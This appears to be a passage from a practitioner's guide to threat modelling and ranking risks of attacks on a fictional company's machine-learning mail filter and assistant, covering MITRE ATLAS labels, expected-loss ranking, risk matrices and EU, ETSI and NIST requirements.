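ATLAS has labelled its techniques by strength of evidence since September 2025. The definitions in MITRE's *Updates* (2025) are:

- Feasible: the technique has worked in research.
- Demonstrated: it has worked in a red-team exercise, where testers play the attacker, or in a demonstration on a realistic system.
- Realized: a threat actor has used it in a real incident.

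*MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes a filter that lets users sort techniques by these labels to prioritise emerging or mature threats. ATLAS now has monthly releases, so a threat model should state which release its labels come from.

The labels apply to techniques, so an assessor has to work out what they imply for a goal. The table shows the result of applying the definitions to the evidence for each of the mail system's goals. The labels in the table are not MITRE's own.

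| Goal | Strongest evidence in this area | Level it would meet |
|---|---|---|
| A: staff stop using the filter | Poisoning experiments on SpamBayes | Feasible |
| B: the filter blocks a bid | Experiments on SpamBayes with a chosen email | Feasible |
| C: a fraudulent message gets through | Spammers hid text in images to get past filters | Realized |
| D: the adversary identifies a training message | Membership inference experiments | Feasible |

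Attackers also tried to poison Gmail's filter, so poisoning a mail filter would count as a realized technique. But they wanted malicious mail to get through, which is closer to goal C than to goal A. Marking goal A as realized because the technique was realized would overstate the evidence for that goal.

An ATLAS label doesn't show how often attackers use a technique. One real incident, however old, is enough for a technique to be labeled "realized". The 2026.07 release gives the lowest label, "feasible", to reading journals and conference papers for information about a target. Attackers may do this every day, but the victim has no way of seeing it.

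### Why incident records miss specific goals

Incident counts seldom record what the attacker wanted, so they are of limited use for checking these judgements. Pustozerova and colleagues plot AI incidents over time and mark those that involve agents, a catalogued flaw or AI security, but these categories don't distinguish an attempt to block one bid from an attempt to disable a whole filter. They also note that there is no standard for reporting security incidents involving AI agents, which makes it difficult to count incidents consistently by goal.

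Practitioners' accounts are often just as unclear. In the 2022 survey, 24 of the 139 practitioners said somebody had circumvented their AI systems. Grosse and colleagues could identify only five attacks on machine learning among these reports, three by evasion and two by poisoning. Of the other answers, nine were too vague to classify, six concerned data breaches and four described other security problems. Two of the three evasion cases were errors by self-driving vehicles, and the respondents doubted that anyone had caused them deliberately.

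Some organisations may have been attacked without knowing it. Interviews with 28 organisations for *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (2020) found that practitioners lacked the tools to detect and respond to attacks on their machine-learning systems. Better monitoring since then may have helped, but mainly with attacks that change something people measure.

Specific goals are especially likely to go unrecorded. If the filter blocks a supplier's bid, the company may assume the supplier didn't bid, and the supplier may assume it lost fairly. Goal D leaves no wrong output to investigate. If goal C succeeds, the company would probably notice the missing money, but might record the case as invoice fraud and never ask how the message got past the filter. By contrast, if goal A succeeds, the whole staff knows that something is wrong.

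Differences in how often companies notice attacks can distort comparisons between goals. Suppose 100 attacks succeed in disabling a filter and another 100 succeed in blocking a single bid. If companies notice 90% of the filter attacks but only 5% of the bid attacks, the records would contain 90 filter attacks and 5 bid attacks, so filter attacks would look 18 times as common.

Evidence can also disappear before anyone looks for it. The EU's AI Act requires logs for some AI systems to be kept for at least six months, but Pustozerova and colleagues warn that six months may be too short for an attack that develops gradually.

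A lack of reported cases is therefore weak evidence against goals B and D. To get better evidence, the company could check its records for invited suppliers who apparently made no offer last year, ask whether they had sent one, and search the blocked mail for any missing bids. A blocked bid wouldn't prove an attack, since the filter also makes ordinary mistakes, but it would give the company a reason to check which messages the filter learned from.

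## From classified goals to a ranked list of risks

Even with patchy evidence about attackers, a company has to decide which risks to deal with first. It can do this in seven steps:

1. List the assets, and the tasks that depend on the machine-learning system.
2. Write down each goal an adversary could have against them.
3. Estimate how likely each goal is to succeed within a year and how much the company would lose.
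4. Rank the goals by expected loss.
5. Choose controls.
6. Give each goal its own test.
7. Set a date for the next review, and name the events that would bring it forward.

A team that starts at step 5 can easily end up with a list of the threats its existing security products address.

### Assets, goals and estimates

*Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a standard from the European body ETSI, requires organisations to keep an inventory of their assets and the dependencies between them. The dependencies matter in the invented company's mail system, where staff reports train the filter, the filter decides which mail the assistant reads, and the assistant can open contracts. Someone who can influence the reports may therefore have a route to the contracts.

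Foundjem and colleagues sort assets into five layers: data, software, storage, systems and networks. Such an inventory would include the filter's parameters and the reported messages, but it could easily leave out a supplier's bid, which isn't a technical resource and doesn't belong to the company. *Risk Management Framework for Machine Learning Security* (Breier, Baldwin and colleagues, 2020) lists tasks as well as assets. "Receiving bids" and "paying invoices" are tasks, and an analyst can derive goal B (the filter blocks one supplier's bid) and goal C (a fraudulent message reaches the finance director) directly from them.

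Each goal needs its own entry, written with the template given earlier. An entry that combined goal A (staff stop using the filter) with goal B would need two likelihoods and two losses.

The likelihood is the chance that somebody tries and succeeds within a year, given the controls already in place. A team can calculate it from estimates of its parts. In the earlier example, a fraudster had at most a 64% chance of getting an invoice past the filter and a one in 50 chance of payment after that, or about 1.3% overall. If 28 such fraudsters tried independently in a year, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 30%.

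Breier and colleagues divide the loss from an attack into its immediate impact and longer-term costs such as missed business, departing customers and fines. Under goal A, staff immediately lose time looking for missing mail, but most of the loss may come later, when malicious messages arrive unfiltered. The team should count the resulting fraud under goal A or goal C, not both.

### Ranking the four goals

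All figures in this table are invented. In Goal D, an adversary finds out whether an employee's message was in the training data.

| Goal | Chance per year | Loss if it happens | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| C: a fraudulent message reaches the finance director, who pays | 30% | €250,000 | €75,000 |
| A: staff stop using the filter | 5% | €400,000 | €20,000 |
| B: the filter blocks one supplier's bid | 1% | €1,000,000 | €10,000 |
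| D: the adversary identifies a training message | 2% | €500,000 | €10,000 |

The expected loss is the chance multiplied by the loss. It is an average over many years, and in most years the company would lose nothing to goals A, B and D.

Goal C is well ahead, but its lead depends on estimates nobody can make precisely. Goal A would match goal C's expected loss if its chance were 18.75% a year, and would pass it at 20%, with an expected loss of €80,000. Goal D would match goal C at 15%, and goal B at only 7.5% because its loss is so large.

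A range is therefore more honest than a single figure. Suppose the team thinks its estimates could be wrong by the following amounts:

| Goal | Plausible chance per year | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|
| C | 15% to 50% | €37,500 to €125,000 |
| A | 1% to 20% | €4,000 to €80,000 |
| B | 0.2% to 5% | €2,000 to €50,000 |
| D | 0.5% to 5% | €2,500 to €25,000 |

Goal C ranks above goal D across all these ranges, and no other ranking holds throughout. Goal A has the best chance of displacing goal C, so the team should spend any extra research time on goal A. It could ask staff how they dealt with the last serious filtering mistake, or find out how many already ask for exemptions.

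Goals B and D have the same expected loss, but they aren't equally dangerous. A company with €800,000 in reserve could survive goal D but might not survive goal B, so it has reason to put goal B first. Expected loss also leaves out harm to other people unless the company has to pay for it. The supplier in goal B loses a contract, and the employee in goal D may suffer in ways that never appear in the company's accounts. The register should record those harms separately so that the people who set priorities can see them.

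### Choosing controls

The next euro can save more when spent on a lower-ranked goal. Suppose phoning suppliers before paying into new accounts costs €10,000 a year in staff time and cuts the chance of goal C from 30% to 5%. This saves €62,500 a year, or €6.25 per euro spent. Checking invited suppliers' blocked mail on closing days might cost €500 a year and cut the chance of goal B from 1% to 0.2%. This saves only €8,000 a year, but that is €16 per euro spent. The company should do both, or just the mail check if that is all it can afford.

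ETSI's standard requires operators to weigh the cost of a control against their tolerance for risk, and some controls will not be worth their cost. If a technical defence against goal D cost €15,000 a year and halved an expected loss of €10,000, the company would spend three times what it saved. Breier and colleagues point out that an organisation can also avoid a risk, transfer it or accept it. The company could avoid much of the risk from goal D by keeping sensitive messages out of the training data, and could transfer some of the risk from goal C to an insurer.

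Goals A and B need different controls even though both consist of false positives. Suppose the company reads a random sample of 50 blocked messages a day, and this halves the expected loss from goal A, saving €10,000 a year. The sample has only about a 5% chance of including the blocked bid, so it reduces the expected loss from goal B by about €500 at most. The closing-day check would almost certainly find the bid, but in an attack that blocked 9,900 legitimate messages a day, it would recover only a few, from invited suppliers. If a register grouped risks by type of error, both goals would appear under "false positives", and a reader might think one control was enough.

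### Tests and reviews

Each test needs a result that would count as failure, agreed beforehand. The thresholds here are examples.

| Goal | Main control | Test | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Daily sample of blocked mail, and a stored copy of last week's filter | Poison a copy of the filter and run the sampling on its output | Nobody raises an alarm within a day, or restoring the old filter takes more than an hour |
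| B | Check of invited suppliers' blocked mail on closing days | Plant a dummy bid in the blocked mail | Nobody finds it before the deadline |
| C | Phone call before paying into a new account | Send the finance department a false invoice | Somebody approves payment without phoning |
| D | Sensitive messages and duplicates kept out of training | Add artificial records to a copy of the filter's training data and try to identify them | The attack identifies more than 1% of them at a false-positive rate of 0.1% |

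These tests check what people do as well as what the model does. ETSI recommends using independent testers with skills relevant to the system, which also prevents a team from assessing its own work.

ETSI also requires organisations to deal with any security risks that arise when they add or change a setting, and recommends that developers treat a major update as a new version and test it again. The invented company retrains its filter every week, so it can't repeat the whole assessment after each change. It could run the automatic tests weekly and redo the ranking once a year. It should redo the ranking sooner after some events, such as a successful attack, a tender much larger than usual, or a decision to let the assistant make payments.

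### The framework of Breier and colleagues

Breier and colleagues start from an organisation's defences instead of its adversaries. They define 31 "evaluation factors", including the quality of labels, the robustness of the model, backups and incident response. Each factor has a base weight from 0 to 5 for how much it contributes to each of confidentiality, integrity and availability. There are separate weights for proactive protection, which prepares for a failure, and reactive protection, which deals with an incident.

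An assessor then rates, again from 0 to 5, how much each factor helps to protect each asset. This rating is the "mapping". For one asset and one property, such as proactive integrity, the relative weight of factor i is

W_i = (base weight_i × mapping_i) / (sum of the same product over all factors)

The assessor also gives each factor an implementation score S_i, from 0 (absent) to 1 (fully in place). The asset's protection score is

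P = sum of W_i × S_i

In their worked example, Breier and colleagues use three factors and suggest what each could represent. For proactive integrity, one of the assets has these values:

| Factor | Base weight | Mapping | Product | Relative weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Load balancing | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Secure data storage | 3 | 2 | 6 | 6/26 = 0.23 |
| Robust model training | 4 | 5 | 20 | 20/26 = 0.77 |

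Suppose the secure storage is half implemented (0.5) and the robust training is mostly in place (0.8). The protection score is then 0.23 × 0.5 + 0.77 × 0.8 = 0.73. Completing the robust training would raise it to 0.88, and completing the storage would raise it to 0.85.

The framework can also compare the cost of these improvements. If Y is the cost of implementing a factor fully, Breier and colleagues set the cost of implementing it to level S at

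((2S − 1)³ + 1) × Y/2

In the example, full storage costs 30,000 units and full robust training costs 12,000. Completing the storage would therefore cost another 15,000 units, while completing the training would cost about 4,700 and raise the score more. The curve reflects a plausible belief that starting a control and perfecting it are the expensive stages, but Breier and colleagues offer no measurements to support it.

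#### What the framework loses

Breier and colleagues classify attacks by the attacker's goal and the attack's specificity, among other features, but neither appears in the formulas. Suppose labelling quality and model robustness each had a relative weight of 0.5 for the integrity of the company's filter. A company that checked every label but had done nothing about reworded messages would score 0.5, and so would a company with a very robust model and unchecked labels. The first company would be exposed to goal C and the second to goal B. In the invented register, the expected losses from those goals differ by a factor of 7.5.

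Adding their definition of specificity wouldn't solve the whole problem, because it covers only error specificity. Goals A and B both need the output "blocked", so the definition wouldn't distinguish them.

The formulas also have no term for likelihood. A protection score of 0.73 describes the company's defences, and it would be the same whether attackers targeted the company every day or never.

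A company could adapt the method by mapping each factor to goals instead of assets. Label checking might then get 5 for goal B and 0 for goal C, and each goal would have its own protection score. The company could weight those scores by expected loss instead of asset value. The adapted framework would help with step 5, after the team has ranked the goals.

### Scoring grids and their main fault

Many organisations avoid percentages. They score each risk for likelihood and for loss, then multiply the scores or look up the combination in a coloured grid, also called a risk matrix. Suppose a company gives likelihood a score of 2 for 1% to 10% a year and 3 for 10% to 50%, and gives loss a score of 3 for €100,000 to €1 million. Two goals could then come out like this:

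| Likelihood | Loss | Grid score | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9% (score 2) | €900,000 (score 3) | 6 | €81,000 |
| 11% (score 3) | €110,000 (score 3) | 9 | €12,100 |

The goal with the lower score has nearly seven times the expected loss. The score depends only on the band each figure falls in, and the grid puts 9% and 11% in different bands but €900,000 and €110,000 in the same one.

Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, analysed this fault mathematically and found that a typical grid can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of risks, perhaps less than 10%. Grids do worst when the more likely risks cause smaller losses, and can then lead to decisions that are worse than random. Goals A to D follow this pattern exactly, since their order by likelihood (C, A, D, B) is the reverse of their order by loss.

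In this case the grid still puts goal C first, with a score of 9. Goals A and D both score 6, although A's expected loss is twice D's. Goal B is on a boundary of both scales. If a likelihood below 1% scores 1 and a loss above €1 million scores 4, small changes in the estimates could give goal B a score of 3, 4, 6 or 8. Cox also warned that two people could give the same risk opposite ratings.

The consultant Julian Talbot (2018) defends grids, arguing that they can be very effective for getting quick results in a workshop and for presenting data, though he accepts that they can mislead in inexperienced or biased hands. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) criticizes grids but lists some of their claimed advantages, including that they are easy to understand and can be used with little data. Also, nobody can tell a 9% chance from an 11% chance for an attack that has never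 happened, so an expected loss of €12,100 looks far more precise than it is.

But a grid still requires that judgement. Anyone choosing between a 2 and a 3 has to decide whether the likelihood is above 10%, and the score doesn't show how close the decision was. Ranges show the uncertainty better. Cox advised using grids cautiously and explaining the judgements behind them. A company can still use a coloured grid in meetings, provided the register contains the underlying estimates and the team ranks the goals by those.

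### What laws and standards ask for

No document discussed here requires a company to state what an adversary wants. Several name types of attack.

#### The EU AI Act

Article 15 of the Act applies only to systems the Act classes as high-risk, and covers their accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, these systems must resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their "use, outputs or performance". The article lists data poisoning, poisoning of pre-trained components, inputs designed to cause mistakes, and attacks on confidentiality.

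"Performance" could describe goal A and "outputs" could describe goal B, but Article 15 doesn't require providers to identify which of these an adversary would want to alter. The phrase "unauthorised third parties" fits an outside fraudster better than an employee who deliberately mislabels messages, so a company that relied on the wording could overlook the threat from its own staff.

The article deals with errors and faults in one paragraph and attacks in the next, but researchers often combine them. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that machine-learning research on robustness covers unwanted changes in outputs whether or not an adversary caused them. A supplier who describes a product as "robust" may therefore have tested it only against accidents.

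These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. Its stated reasons include delays to technical standards and to the national arrangements for checking compliance. As the law firm White & Case reported in *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the regulation took effect on 27 July, six days before the original deadline. Another firm, Cuatrecasas, in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, gives the new dates:

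- 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, in fields such as employment, education and biometrics
- 2 August 2028 for high-risk systems built into products that EU safety law already regulates

The amended text on artificialintelligenceact.eu still lists the same attacks. The fictional company's mail filter is probably not high-risk, but an assistant that screened job applications might be.

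#### ETSI's standard

ETSI's standard also covers systems that aren't high-risk. ETSI adopted it in December 2025, and the deadline for withdrawing conflicting national standards was 30 September 2026. It requires developers and operators to analyse threats and manage risks, and recommends that their threat models cover AI-specific attacks, "such as data poisoning, model inversion, and membership inference". Model inversion means working out sensitive information about the training data from a model's outputs.

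None of its provisions calls for identifying the adversary's goal. If a team at the invented company worked only from those three examples, it would probably find goals A and B under poisoning and goal D under membership inference. It could miss goal C, which relies on evasion and has the largest expected loss. A busy team may treat the examples as a checklist, even though the words "such as" show that the list is incomplete and another provision requires systems to withstand adversarial attacks in general.

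#### NIST and ISO

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, published in 2023, is voluntary guidance on making AI more trustworthy and reducing its risks, many of which involve no adversary. NIST's newer draft, *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence*, by Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, deals more directly with security, including securing AI systems, using AI for defence and resisting attacks that use AI. According to Mondaq's *NIST Issues Preliminary Draft Of Cyber AI Profile*, its tables list desired outcomes under six functions (govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover), each with a proposed priority from 1 to 3. These outcomes describe what the defender should achieve, so a company would have to work out which of them matter for goal B or goal C.

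The profile was still unfinished in late 2026. NIST released the preliminary draft in December 2025 and planned a fuller one for 2026, but its project page, *Cyber SI Profile*, still listed the status as "Reviewing Comments" and showed no later draft. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI, as MeriTalk explains in *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. Readers may need to search for the profile under both "AI" and "SI".

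MeriTalk also reports that NIST plans to update its incident response guidance. One part would cover cybersecurity incidents involving AI, and a possible second part would cover misuse, malfunctions and other unintended actions. This division would suit a register that records whether the objective behind a harmful event came from an outsider, a user or the system itself.

ISO/IEC 27005 is an international standard that gives general guidance on managing information security risks. Breier and colleagues recommend using an established method of this kind because it makes risk analysis repeatable. They cite the 2018 edition, which was replaced in 2022, so a company using their framework should check any references to the standard against the current text. They also observe that most such standards predate the large-scale use of machine learning. A team following one would still need to add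 goals like D, which exist only because a model learns from data.

### Signs of a poor assessment

A reviewer can often recognise a weak assessment without knowing much about the system.

- It lists techniques but no goals. Foundjem and colleagues collected 93 threats from ATLAS, incident reports and research papers. Copying all of them into a register would look thorough, but nobody can estimate the loss from "data poisoning" without knowing what the poisoner wants.
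- It offers one accuracy figure as evidence for every goal, although blocking the bid or delivering the false invoice would barely change that figure. Such figures will become easier to find, because Article 15 requires providers of high-risk systems to declare them.
- Every goal has the same rating. If all the risks are "high", the assessment gives no help in deciding what to do first.
- The estimates have no reasons or ranges. A useful question is what would have to change for the second goal on the list to become the first. An assessor who has thought about the figures should be able to answer it in a sentence.
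- A control appears beside a goal it can't affect. An entry that relies on the overall error rate to detect goal B is an example.
- No test can fail. "We test the filter regularly" doesn't commit anyone to act on the results.
- The assessment describes an older system. One that a team wrote before the assistant could send files won't include goal E (the assistant sends a named contract to an outside address), however carefully the team ranked everything else.
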